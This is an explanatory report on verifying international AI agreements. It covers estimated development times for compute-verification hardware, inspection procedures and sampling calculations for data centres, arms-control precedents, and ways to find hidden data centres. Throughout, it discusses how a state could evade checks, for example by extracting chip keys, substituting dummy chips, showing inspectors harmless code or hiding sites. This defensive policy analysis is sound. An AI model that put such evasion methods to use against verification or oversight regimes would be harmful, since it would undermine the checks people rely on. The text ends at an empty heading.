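# How long AI verification methods would take to build, and what inspections can do in the meantime

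## What verification has to achieve and how development times are estimated

AI verification means checking whether states or companies keep agreed rules on developing and using artificial intelligence. It includes any process or tool that gives one party well-founded confidence that another is complying, usually by making violations likely to be detected. The idea comes from arms control. Governments that fear catastrophic accidents or misuse may want to limit the most powerful AI systems, but each has reason to suspect that a rival would secretly continue and pull ahead. Rivals that cannot check each other's compliance may not sign an agreement, even if they would all prefer a limit that everyone kept.

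Some verification methods, such as sending inspectors to count chips, need no new technology. Many others exist only as designs, and a government that wanted them would first have to fund years of research and manufacturing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives rough estimates of how long each method would take to develop.

The literature borrows the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover is the party whose compliance is in question, and the verifier is the party that checks it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the prover can be a company or a government, and a government would in turn have to constrain the companies on its territory. The verifier can be a rival government, as when the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's arsenals,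 or a third party such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In a treaty between equals, each state is both prover and verifier.

Most proposals centre on compute, which means both the specialised chips that train and run AI models and the amount of calculation they do, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation). Training sets a model's weights, the numbers inside it, and inference runs the finished model to produce output. Compute is easier to verify than algorithms or data because chips are physical objects made in a handful of factories, whereas algorithms and data fit on a disk. The European Union's AI Act already puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that none of the EU, the United States and Britain had set up an independent technical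 means of checking the totals that developers report.

### Declared and undeclared computing

The prover first declares which chips it owns and what it has done with them. The verifier then has to check the declared activity and rule out undeclared activity. Baker and colleagues split each of these tasks in two. A declaration can be false, as when a state reports a climate simulation but was training a model, or it can truthfully describe something the agreement forbids. Undeclared work can run on known chips during hours missing from the records, or on chips in a building that nobody has reported.

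A violator needs only one of these four routes and will take the one with the least chance of discovery. Suppose a verifier would catch nine in ten false declarations but only three in ten hidden data centres. A well-advised violator would then hide a data centre, and better tools for checking declarations would not raise the chance of catching it above about three in ten. Baker and colleagues judge whole verification regimes by this weakest-link rule, though they note that a prover might also add up small violations along several routes. An agreement therefore has to wait until the last of the four checks is ready, unless inspectors or informants can make up for the missing one.

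Proving that chips did nothing forbidden is harder than proving that some of them did a particular job. A prover can show that a job was done by producing the result, but to rule out forbidden work it has to account for nearly all the working hours of nearly all its chips. Verifiers would do much of this accounting by sampling and approximation, so a small enough violation would fall within the margin of error. Baker and colleagues therefore consider only large-scale use, which they define as thousands of high-end chips working for several months.

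### Evidence, genuineness and secrets

Every verification tool must supply evidence, assure the verifier that the evidence is genuine, and protect the prover's secrets. For example, a meter that records the electricity drawn by a row of AI chips supplies evidence in the form of readings. These are of little use unless the verifier knows that this is the meter it approved, that nobody has opened it, and that the readings arrive unaltered. The prover will refuse the meter if the readings, or something hidden inside the casing, reveal what the chips are computing.

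Producing evidence is often easier than making it hard to fake. Scher and Thiergart consider it technically straightforward to build a chip that reports its own location. But the chip signs its reports with a secret cryptographic key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart estimate that if existing chips don't protect their keys well enough, better ones would take at least two more years.

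Secrecy conflicts with the other two demands. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) describes a transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness needed to demonstrate compliance seems to make a state less secure. For example, giving a verifier a copy of a model's weights gives it the model. The verifier also has secrets to protect, as Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification*. A test of whether a model understands biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge about them, and a prover who has seen the test in advance can build a model that passes it but still defies its purpose.

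So the prover fears that the device leaks information, and the verifier fears that the prover has tampered with it. The remedy is mutual vetting, in which each side examines the design and the finished hardware until it is satisfied. This may be close to impossible for a leading AI chip, because companies keep the designs secret and nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished chip without destroying it, as Harack and colleagues note. Harack and colleagues see more promise in separate devices, each built for one narrow job, which the two sides could make together in older and simpler factories.

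### The adversary

How secure a tool must be depends on who might attack it. Scher and Thiergart consider the most capable states, which would physically possess the chips and spend billions of dollars on AI and possibly billions more on evading the checks. They want verification and enforcement to make a violation orders of magnitude harder for such a state, for instance by making a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long. They also warn that a state might be able to use methods that AI companies avoid only because they are somewhat more expensive.

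Confidential computing shows that a tool can be ready for companies but not for states. It uses chip features that keep code and data hidden from the machine's owner and can attest to which program ran. The non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated it in a trial, in which the parties inspected the code together, then ran it on private data from several organisations without exposing that data. Harack thinks regulators could apply the approach at scale today and that it is probably good enough for commercial models. But Harack would not rely on it for state secrets, because its designers had commercial customers in mind and did not build it to withstand a determined effort by the United States or China.

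A state differs from a company partly in skill and money, and partly in how much it controls the surroundings. A company that tampers with its chips has to worry about employees who might report it and a government that can search the premises, whereas a state can classify the project, choose the staff and keep the police away.

Ansari sorts adversaries into three tiers. Companies would mostly attack the software, by altering a chip's built-in code or disguising their workloads, and existing security techniques can in principle stop these attacks. Well-funded groups outside government could also read secrets from a chip's power use or disrupt its checks with sudden voltage changes. States have laboratories that can open a chip and rewire its circuits. This attack is slow and works on one chip at a time, and Ansari considers it economically implausible across thousands of chips. Ansari is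 more worried that a state could plant a hidden flaw at the factory, because it would affect every chip in a production run.

Ansari therefore concludes that equipment used to verify states' compliance need not be tamper-proof, meaning able to prevent interference or disable itself. It only needs to be tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves traces, which is roughly how the IAEA works. This standard is much easier to meet, but it assumes that someone will inspect the equipment for traces, so a state that refuses inspectors gets little benefit from it.

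### Two scales of feasibility

Scher and Thiergart give most methods both a grade and a range of years. "High" means they know of no major technological hurdle and think "the world basically knows how to do this". "Medium" means the method needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. "Low" means the method is either particularly intractable politically or very difficult technically.

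The estimates in years cover the time to design and implement a method, and a method with a higher grade can take longer. Locating chips by timing their replies to distant servers is graded "high" and is estimated to take two to four years, while a firmware-based operating licence for existing chips is graded "medium" and is estimated to take one to three. Methods that depend on new chips tend to be slow whatever their grade, because the new chips have to make up a large share of all compute before the methods are much use.

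All the estimates assume that the major powers have the kind of political will the United States had after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Money and legal authority would then arrive quickly, and for most methods technical research would take up most of the development time. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic. They describe the estimates as quick and preliminary, and have low confidence in most of them.

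The estimates count from when governments commit themselves, so a five-year estimate from November 2024 falls to three years by November 2026 only if somebody has done the work in between. The label "low" also covers very different kinds of obstacles. A frightening incident could remove a political objection within weeks, but it would not make difficult engineering easy.

Ansari's April 2026 scale sorts 20 hardware mechanisms into four tiers. It adapts technology readiness levels, the nine steps engineers use to rate how far an invention has progressed from first concept to working product.

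| Tier | Readiness level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Working prototypes or production systems exist | Physical inspection of data centres |
| Near-term | 4–6 | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Locating chips with software |
| Requires R&D | 2–3 | Technically plausible, no working prototype | Counting FLOP inside the chip |
| Speculative | 1 | A concept with no clear route to a product | Training runs that start only when several governments sign |

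Ansari records how much of each mechanism already exists, whereas Scher and Thiergart estimate how much work remains. Ansari's tiers have no dates. They also do not assume a particular kind of adversary, so Ansari gives several mechanisms two ratings. For example, software that recognises AI training from a data centre's activity is rated deployable now if the operator cooperates, but only near-term if the operator is trying to fool it.

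Ansari also found a mismatch between the mechanisms available now and those a multilateral treaty would need. Domestic regulators can do much with what they already have, such as the billing records of cloud companies. But of the six mechanisms Ansari puts at the core of a treaty, four are in the "requires R&D" tier: counting FLOP on the chip, cryptographic proof of training, off-switches built into chips, and the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), a secure processor in a protective enclosure that monitors or restricts an AI chip. The other two are physical inspection and controls on the chip supply chain. States could use inspection and at least part of the supply-chain controls now, so the mismatch is only partial and lies in the electronics. The ratings are one author's reading of the published literature, without a panel of experts, and Ansari allows that companies or intelligence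 agencies may have made more progress in secret.

### From a design to an installed tool

A verification method has to go through five stages before it is part of a working regime: research, adversarial testing, mutual vetting, mass production and installation. Published estimates start and end at different stages, so they look more contradictory than they are.

For new chips with stronger security, Scher and Thiergart allow two to five years, including the time the chips need to become a large share of compute. Ansari uses figures from Aarne and colleagues, who expected 18 months to four years of development and then four years of deployment, or roughly six to eight years in all. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software*, a forecast on the web forum LessWrong, estimates six to twelve years from early 2026. This includes three to seven years to develop fully tamper-proof hardware and three to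 five to replace the chips in major data centres. Both of these longer estimates are based on a January 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, so they are not independent. The LessWrong forecast only subtracts about a year for progress since then, and its author is unsure about that adjustment. Most of the remaining disagreement probably reflects different political assumptions. Scher and Thiergart assume an emergency, while the forecast assumes good funding and willing chip makers in fairly normal times.

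Research can take less time than the later stages. Harack and colleagues think that developers could design, build and deploy some devices that sit outside the AI chip in as little as several months of focused work, though they say the difficulty, cost and duration of a large-scale rollout remain open questions. The next stage is adversarial testing, or "red teaming", in which skilled attackers try to defeat a prototype and the designers revise it when an attack succeeds. Baker and colleagues list red teaming among the work still to do, and warn that a prover could likely get round the technical tools until the field makes substantial progress.

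Commercial products skip the mutual vetting stage. Ordinary buyers of AI chips do not usually worry that the manufacturer has hidden a backdoor for a foreign government, but treaty partners must consider this risk for every firm in the supply chain, from the chip's designer to the maker of its memory. Scher and Thiergart think that for this reason alone, building a data centre that rival states both trust might take years of collaboration. The best precedent they cite is a small family of open-source security processors, which are far slower than any AI chip.

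How long production and installation take depends on the tool. A simple auxiliary processor is easier to mass-produce than a leading AI chip. Scher and Thiergart estimate one to two years to develop such a device, then about one year to manufacture it and fit it to existing machines. Managers can save time by overlapping these stages, but if testers find a flaw after production has started, the first hundred thousand devices may have to be scrapped.

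In a rough overall assessment in 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on the computing done in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. They expected verification for AI-enabled weapons to be limited even then.

### How quickly new chips displace old ones

Installation time should be calculated separately, because any plan that relies on new chips will take at least as long as installing them. The calculation estimates how long it would take for most of the world's compute to have a verification feature if every AI chip made after some date included one.

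The answer depends on how fast sales grow. As Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep multiplying at that rate, so does the total ever sold, at least approximately. Call the total on the start date 1. After t years it is 2.5^t, and if nobody retires any chips the old ones still amount to 1. Their share of the total is therefore 2.5^(−t), and the share made after the start date is

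1 − 2.5^(−t)

which comes to 60% after one year, 84% after two and 94% after three. As a check, Epoch AI's estimate in November 2026 was that total capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, which by the same reasoning means that about 62% of it was less than a year old.

Real deployment would be slower, partly because factories take time to switch to a new design. Using older data, with growth of 2.3-fold a year, Epoch AI found that a generation of Nvidia chips typically takes about four years from its introduction to fall below half of the company's cumulative computing power, partly because a generation stays on sale for years. Growth has also slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023 and may slow further. Epoch AI sees some signs of this, though they are not statistically significant.

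An agreement to limit AI could be the biggest cause of delay in deploying the chips meant to verify it. If the agreement froze chip sales at their level on the start date, the stock of old chips would equal about 1.1 years of sales. New chips would then make up t/(1.1 + t) of the total after t years, which is 48% after one year, 65% after two and 73% after three.

Even on the fast path, as many old chips are running after three years as on the first day. Their share falls to 6% because the total has grown almost sixteenfold. The old chips still provide a lot of compute. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, by Epoch AI's count, the supplier Broadcom shipped TPUs, the AI chips designed by Google, with the computing power of 2 million H100s, the Nvidia chip usually used as the unit of comparison. That would be enough for 200 clusters of 10,000 H100s each, all large-scale by Baker and colleagues'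 definition. Better algorithms also make old chips more useful as they age. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later.

A state that wanted to cheat would use chips that lack the verification feature. The verifier can ask for these chips to be destroyed, which is expensive, or keep them under guard, or retrofit them with an external device that does the same job. Many proposals take the retrofit approach, using boxes, seals and cable taps that leave the chip itself unchanged. Scher and Thiergart estimate a lead time of one to three years for adding a secure processor and enclosure to existing machines, compared with two to five years for new chips. Retrofitting would require finding each machine and getting physical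 access to it.

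## Inspecting declared data centres

Inspectors who can enter a data centre can start checking it before anyone has built a retrofit device. They can count the chips, seal the racks and watch the doors with existing equipment. Scher and Thiergart wrote their report at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. MIRI's *Summary* of the report describes inspections and cameras as possible almost immediately if the parties agree to grant access.

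The closest precedents are treaties on nuclear missiles. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and sent inspectors to each other's bases. START I, signed in 1991, and New START, signed in 2010, relied on inspectors to check compliance with limits on long-range weapons. A regime for AI chips could copy much of these treaties' inspection procedures.

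### The steps of an inspection

Each state would first declare the data centres that hold its AI chips, with a floor plan of each site, the number and type of chips, and an identifier for every chip. The INF declarations were about as detailed. According to a Federation of American Scientists account of the first inspections, the declarations gave each site's latitude and longitude to the second. They also listed the missiles and launchers there, the dimensions and weight of each type, and the boundary of the area open to inspection.

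Inspectors would then make a baseline visit to every declared site to confirm or correct the figures. In *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history of the American inspection agency, Harahan (1993) records that ten-person American teams made 133 baseline inspections in 60 days. In the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Head Home After Viewing Missile Facilities*, an officer of the agency said the job was "basically to count and record." Inspectors' tools were also simple. The equipment list in the State Department's *START Treaty Annex 8 to the Inspection Protocol* begins with five 30-metre measuring tapes and ten 3-metre ones for each American team.

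Inspectors would pick chip identifiers at random from the declaration and ask the operator to show them those chips. This would expose chips that the operator has declared but moved elsewhere. To find chips that are present but undeclared, inspectors would also pick racks at random and check every chip in them against the declaration.

A printed serial number is weak evidence, because a state could copy the number of a missing chip onto a dummy. Scher and Thiergart estimate that it would take one to three years to develop identifiers that a state could not easily forge, such as a well-protected secret key or a physical irregularity unique to each chip. Until then, inspectors could ask the operator to run a timed calculation on each chosen chip, which a dummy would fail.

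Seals keep a count valid after the inspectors leave. An inspector puts a numbered seal across a rack's door, photographs it, and checks on the next visit that the same seal is there and intact. Chips and cables fail, so technicians will sometimes have to break a seal. They would need to log each repair and do it on camera.

Data centres already have security cameras, but an operator could feed old footage into its own system. Scher and Thiergart therefore think inspectors would more likely install their own. These cameras would point at the chips and show whether anyone adds, removes or modifies chips, or changes the cables between them.

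Inspectors would also watch the perimeter and the gates, so that chips could not leave or arrive unnoticed. The INF Treaty is again a model. Up to 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile plant at Votkinsk, near the Ural Mountains, and monitored its exits around the clock, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah.

A power check compares the electricity a site uses with the amount its declared chips should need. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. A thousand undeclared H100s would add about 1.3 megawatts, or 1%, which normal changes in workload and cooling could easily hide. The check is therefore useful mainly for finding large discrepancies. It is less reliable when a site mixes old and new chips, or AI chips and ordinary computers.

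Short-notice visits stop the operator from preparing for the inspectors. According to a Soviet description of the INF procedure, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, inspectors landed at an agreed entry point without having said which site they would visit. They had up to 24 hours to name it, the hosts had nine hours to take them there, and the visit could last up to 24 hours. Under the treaty's inspection protocol, the team leader then had two hours to hand over a written report, to which the hosts could add comments.

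### How many chips to check

Checking every chip in a large data centre would take weeks, so inspectors would check a random sample. Suppose a site has declared N chips, k of them are missing, and inspectors check n. Each missing chip has a chance of n/N of being in the sample and a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping it. The chance that all the missing chips escape is approximately

(1 − n/N)^k

Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives the sample size with a 95% chance of exposing a gap:

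n = N(1 − 0.05^(1/k))

The IAEA's inspectors use the same kind of formula to decide how many containers of nuclear material to examine. For a site with 100,000 declared chips, it gives these figures:

| Chips missing | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 300 |
| 100 | about 2,950 |
| 10 | about 25,900 |
| 1 | 95,000 |

As long as the sample is a small part of the total, the number of checks needed is about 3N/k, so finding a gap one-tenth the size takes about ten times as many checks. If one check takes ten minutes, a ten-person team working in pairs could do 300 checks in ten hours, well within the 24 hours of an INF visit, but would need almost 100 hours to do 2,950.

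Inspectors can spread this work over several visits. If 100 chips are missing, one sample of 300 has a 26% chance of revealing that, but ten separate samples of 300 have a combined 95% chance, provided the chips stay missing throughout.

A state gains little by taking a few chips from each of many sites. Suppose it removes 90 chips from each of 20 data centres, all declared to hold 100,000. With 300 checks per site, inspectors would have about a 24% chance of detecting the removal at any given site, but a more than 99% chance of detecting it at one or more of the 20.

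The formula assumes that inspectors choose the sample themselves and always recognise a dummy, and that the operator cannot move chips ahead of them. Cameras and seals help to keep chips in place during a visit. If inspectors miss half the dummies, the sample has to double, from 300 to about 600 in the easiest case. The calculation covers only the chips at declared sites, so it does not help to find a hidden data centre.

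### Access in place of technology

Scher and Thiergart argue that access can often make up for tools that are not ready. For example, today's chips probably would not be secure if a state tried to open and alter them, but a camera would show someone doing it. The same applies to firmware licences, which are built-in programs that stop a chip from working unless a regulator renews its permission. Scher and Thiergart think a state could very likely defeat such a licence on existing chips, but that it might work if inspectors also had cameras in the building.

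Inspectors with enough access could also read the code running on a group of chips and judge whether it was part of a large training run, which no device can yet do reliably.

American inspectors arrived at Votkinsk in July 1988, but the X-ray machine planned for looking inside missile canisters did not start working until March 1990. The treaty still let them weigh and measure the canisters, and look inside eight of them a year. The delay is a useful check on Scher and Thiergart's estimate of under two years for jointly monitored perimeters, because inspectors can stand at a gate from the first day but may have to wait much longer for their best equipment.

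The table sets Scher and Thiergart's grades and estimates beside the tools that each kind of access could replace, at least in part.

| Access | Grade and estimate | Immature tool it could replace | What the prover reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips by identifier | High, under 1 year | Chips that securely report their own location | Number, type and arrangement of chips |
| Jointly monitored perimeter and gates | High, under 2 years | Chips that securely report their own location | Deliveries and staff movements |
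| Switching chips off | High, under 1 year | Devices that monitor or restrict a running chip | Very little |
| Inspectors reading code | Medium, 1–2 years | Devices that classify work without exposing it | Code, and probably the design of models |

Engineering can also substitute for access. Scher and Thiergart suggest that regulators could govern chips remotely, without even knowing where they were, if the chips had strong enough tamper-proofing. Governments can therefore rely partly on access and partly on engineering for verification, but only access is available at short notice.

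Inspectors' access tends to produce evidence that is hard to fake, but also to expose the prover's secrets. It therefore works best for facts that are not very secret, such as how many chips are in a room, and worst for facts about code.

### Switching chips off

A chip without power cannot train a model, and inspectors can confirm that the power is off without learning anything about the chip's software. An operator could disconnect a whole data centre from the grid and from its backup supply. Inspectors would then check the electricity meter and any generators on the site, and might also check from outside for waste heat.

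An operator could also unplug only the AI chips. Scher and Thiergart point out that the operator could show the chips are idle in many ways, because they need racks, cooling and network equipment to run. For instance, the operator could pull the chips out of the racks and stack them on a table. Inspectors could then lock them in sealed containers, which are much easier to check than running machines because inspectors on a later visit need to confirm only that the seals are intact.

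The main drawback of a shutdown is that it may disrupt valuable work or critical services, and cutting the power to a whole building would also stop any ordinary computers inside. Scher and Thiergart therefore see a shutdown as a measure for emergencies and transitions. It could, for example, keep chips out of use while inspectors finish their baseline visits. It is also easy to reverse, so it is reassuring only while inspectors or their cameras remain.

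### Where access falls short

Computing is harder to inspect than manufacturing because it leaves no bulky product. A training run completed between two visits leaves only a file that fits on a few disks, whereas a missile built in that time would still exist at the second visit.

Occasional visits would probably miss a forbidden training run. Suppose a state has 20 declared data centres, and inspectors make 20 random visits a year, the highest annual number of short-notice visits the INF Treaty allowed. If one site hosts a 90-day run, each visit has about a 1.2% chance (1/20 × 90/365) of reaching that site during the run. The chance that at least one of the 20 visits catches it is about 22%. Raising that chance to 95% would take roughly 240 visits a year, an average of one a month to each site.

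Even a well-timed visit might find nothing, because an operator with nine hours' warning, as under the INF Treaty, could save the forbidden run and switch to a permitted one. Between visits, cameras show people moving chips and cables, but they don't show which program is running.

Resident inspectors who could read the code at any time would also cover the gap for software. But Scher and Thiergart think that in some futures where states need verification, the code and weights of advanced AI systems will be among a government's most sensitive secrets, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons. A government might therefore refuse to let foreign inspectors read its code, even if it would let them count its chips.

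Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors could find it difficult to be sure that the code they are shown is the code that is running. An operator could show them a harmless program while the chips run a different one. To rule this out, inspectors need a trustworthy link between the code they read and the chips in the racks, which secure hardware would provide.

One compromise is to let inspectors read code only briefly, to learn which patterns of power use and network traffic go with permitted work. Another is to cut most of the cables between small groups of chips, so that inspectors can rule out some kinds of large training run by looking at the wiring. Both reduce the need for access to code, but neither is as informative as reading it continuously.

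### The arms-control record

States have set up inspectorates quickly when they wanted to. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987, and within six weeks Reagan had ordered the creation of the On-Site Inspection Agency. According to Harahan's chronology, the first 40 staff arrived on 8 February 1988, practice inspections at 31 American sites began in April, and the treaty entered into force on 1 June. The first real inspection took place on 1 July, less than five months after the first staff arrived.

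Other treaties took longer to reach that point. The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I in July 1991, but the Soviet Union then broke up, leaving nuclear weapons in four successor states. The treaty did not enter into force until December 1994. *START I Treaty Inspection Regime Opens* (Carey, 1995) reported that baseline inspections would begin in March 1995. The dates of New START's signature and entry into force come from *The New START Treaty* (Congressional Research Service, 2016), and the date of the first American inspection in Russia comes from *Commencement of New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty Inspection Activities* (State Department, 2011).

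| Treaty | Signed | In force | First inspections | Signature to inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF | December 1987 | June 1988 | July 1988 | 7 months |
| START I | July 1991 | December 1994 | March 1995 | 43 months |
| New START | April 2010 | February 2011 | April 2011 | 12 months |

In all three cases, inspectors started within about three months of the treaty entering into force. Most of the wait was for ratification, a delay that Scher and Thiergart largely remove by assuming strong political will. The INF example makes their estimate of under one year for chip counts look reasonable. But the American agency started with relevant expertise, since many of its first team leaders were career officers trained in Russian and Soviet affairs, and others had commanded missile units. No comparable group of officials has experience of inspecting AI data centres.

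The inspectorates were small. Harahan reports an initial estimate that the American side of the INF Treaty would need up to 400 people, including escorts for Soviet inspectors, and more than $120 million a year. The agency later took on other treaties, and Harahan's encyclopedia entry *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* says it grew to 760 people between 1991 and 1994. The Federation of American Scientists' *First American Inspections* says each side could have only 200 inspectors on its approved list at a time, plus another 200 people to monitor the factory gates.

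Over the 13 years of INF inspections, the United States carried out 851 and the Soviet Union and its successors 540, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001). Inspections were most frequent at the start. Harahan's running totals imply that the United States made 244 in the first treaty year, 102 in the second and 75 in the third. The yearly quota of short-notice visits also fell, from 20 in each of the first three years to 15 and then 10.

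Under the START I nuclear arms treaty, the two sides had about four months to inspect 71 facilities in the former Soviet Union and 38 in the United States. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that START I allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year and New START allowed 18, though some New START inspections covered what had taken two under START I. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the United States and Russia each used all 18 in New START's first year.

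### How chips differ from missiles and nuclear material

Because missiles are large, INF inspections could be much less intrusive. Inspectors could search only buildings, containers and vehicles big enough to hold a missile, a launcher or another item covered by the treaty. An AI chip fits in a bag, so guards at a data centre's gate would have to search every box and visitor, and inspectors looking for undeclared chips would have grounds to open almost any cupboard.

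There are also far more AI chips than there were missiles. The INF Treaty covered about 2,700 missiles, while Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that the world had a few million high-performance AI chips, and the number has grown rapidly since. The missile inspectors' workload fell because the treaty partners destroyed the missiles, but under most proposed AI agreements, the chips would stay in use and new ones would keep arriving.

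The INF Treaty banned a class of objects, so finding a single missile after the deadline would have proved a violation. An AI agreement would more likely ban certain uses of a legal object. The closest parallel under the INF Treaty was telling apart two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe how experts built a detector that distinguished the missiles by the neutrons their warheads gave off. They contrast this with AI, where verifiers have no comparable physical measurement that would reveal a dangerous system in advance.

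Chip inspections can also be compared with the IAEA's inspections of nuclear material. IAEA inspectors audit a state's records of its uranium and plutonium, measure samples, and use seals and cameras between visits. Much of the material is powder or liquid, so the measurements always have some error, but inspectors can count chips exactly. However, stolen chips are harder to detect because they don't emit radiation as nuclear material does, or anything else distinctive, and they look much like other electronics. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips continuously from the factory onwards.

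Fujimoto and Benz point out that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies are leading the development of AI. A government would need laws requiring these companies to admit foreign inspectors. The Hercules Aerospace Company's plant at Magna is a precedent, since it hosted Soviet inspectors under the treaty.

### Objections and replies

Governments may worry that inspectors are spies. Arms-control treaties dealt with this risk by limiting who could come and where they could go. Under START I, each side could list at most 400 inspectors and 300 resident monitors, few enough for the FBI to check every Soviet name. The FBI's director also chose the American inspection agency's deputy director for counterintelligence.

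Governments trust resident inspectors less than visiting ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* explains that START's negotiators worried more about resident inspectors because those inspectors spent more time in the country and could move around more freely. A host could therefore reject a proposed resident inspector for any reason, but needed serious grounds, such as a criminal conviction, to reject a visiting one. AI verification needs continuous coverage, so it would depend more on resident inspectors.

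Scher and Thiergart respond by proposing limits on what resident inspectors can communicate. The inspectors would live at the site, have limited contact with their home country, and report little more than whether the operator was keeping the rules. This should protect a model's weights, which are far too large to memorise. It would protect ideas less well, because an engineer who has spent a year reading a rival's code will remember its best tricks after going home. Using inspectors from neutral countries would reduce this risk, though they could still sell the ideas.

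Military sites are harder to open to inspectors than commercial ones. Harack and colleagues assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret purposes, and that an agreement may have to cover these uses. Governments will sometimes admit inspectors to very sensitive places, as they did under START I. Brigadier General Gregory Govan, who directed the American inspection agency, said in 1995 that the parties would be "letting one another into the most secret places that we have had". He added that foreign inspectors would enter places closed even to many members of the American armed forces. But those inspectors examined missiles without asking to see the plans for using them, while inspectors who read military AI code might see something much closer to the plans.

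A simpler remedy is to house AI chips separately. Scher and Thiergart recommend against putting AI data centres inside sensitive military facilities, and favour putting AI chips in separate buildings from ordinary computers. Inspectors could then count the chips without seeing unrelated secrets, power checks would be more accurate, and shutting the chips down would not disable anything else. Governments could make this choice now, while many data centres are still being planned, because moving chips later would be expensive.

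There may also be too few inspectors. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts. At the pace of the American baseline inspections in 1988, an inspectorate of similar size to the American one would need about seven and a half months to visit them all, or less if it could skip those without AI chips. But a 10-megawatt site can run more than 7,000 H100s, and developers may be able to link smaller clusters into one large training run. Lowering the threshold to one megawatt would add thousands of sites, perhaps tens of thousands. Governments could reduce the number by moving scattered AI chips into a few large data centres, without changing who owns or uses the chips.

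Counting chips and checking seals takes some training, but reading code takes rare expertise. Scher and Thiergart estimate that only hundreds to thousands of people can contribute to advanced AI, chip design or chip manufacturing. Many of them work for the companies under inspection, so hiring them as inspectors would create conflicts of interest. Scher and Thiergart suggest that AI systems could eventually help inspectors by reading the code and disclosing only their conclusions, but both sides would have to trust those systems.

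Inspections also depend on the host's continuing consent. Russia blocked New START inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023 (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *New START Fact Sheet*, 2024). The treaty expired in February 2026. A refusal at least warns the other parties, who can respond by closing their own sites or ending their own restraint. But a state that expelled inspectors from its data centres could use the chips for forbidden work the same day. Satellites would still show the buildings, but not what the chips inside were doing.

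## Finding undeclared data centres and chips

Inspectors can count chips only in buildings they know about. To find a data centre that a state has not declared, the other parties would need satellites, electricity data, financial records, spies and informants.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that each of these methods could be working in under a year. They grade power-grid analysis "medium" and the rest "high". The estimates are short because intelligence agencies already use such methods against other targets and would mainly have to redirect them to AI. But the grades cover only how soon a method would be available, not how often it would find a data centre that a state had tried to hide.

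### Buildings, heat and electricity

Satellite photographs can show a data centre under construction, along with its substation and backup generators. The finished building is harder to tell from a warehouse or factory. The best clue is probably the cooling equipment, since almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a public search in which analysts find candidate sites from news reports and satellite images, then study building permits and company documents. For example, Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* judges that one building is running because the moving fans on its cooling towers left coloured streaks in the image.

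Even a clear picture of a data centre does not show whether it contains AI chips. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data centres' electricity went to computing other than AI, so a search would turn up many data centres not used for AI.

Thermal imaging can show whether a site is operating. *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, by the monitoring company SynMax, describes a drone flight over a 50-megawatt building due to start up in October 2025. The roof was uniformly cold, so the company concluded that the building was not yet running. Infrared satellites could look for buildings that stay at nearly the same temperature all day, a sign that they are running. Unlike drones, satellites don't need permission from the state they pass over.

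Electricity records can also help find undeclared AI data centres, which draw a large, steady load day and night. However, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do the same. The verifier also needs the utility's cooperation to get the records. A state could avoid the grid altogether, for example by using naval reactors. Scher and Thiergart note that these reactors produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts, and 100 megawatts would run about 77,000 H100s.

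Sensors in the ground can detect the vibration of fans and compressors, even from an underground site. They have to be close to the site, so they are useful for confirming a suspicion but of little use for searching a whole country.

Investigators could also trace spending. Epoch AI estimates the cost of the Chester site at $3.1 billion for computing power equal to 88,000 H100s, or about $35,000 per H100-equivalent. A hidden site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s would therefore cost roughly $350 million. A major power could hide that sum in a secret budget, but it would still have to buy chips, transformers and chillers from companies that keep records.

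Intercepted messages might expose those purchases or the people making them. They are less likely to expose the training itself, because most of its traffic stays inside the building and a careful operator can disconnect the chips from the internet.

### How small a data centre can be found

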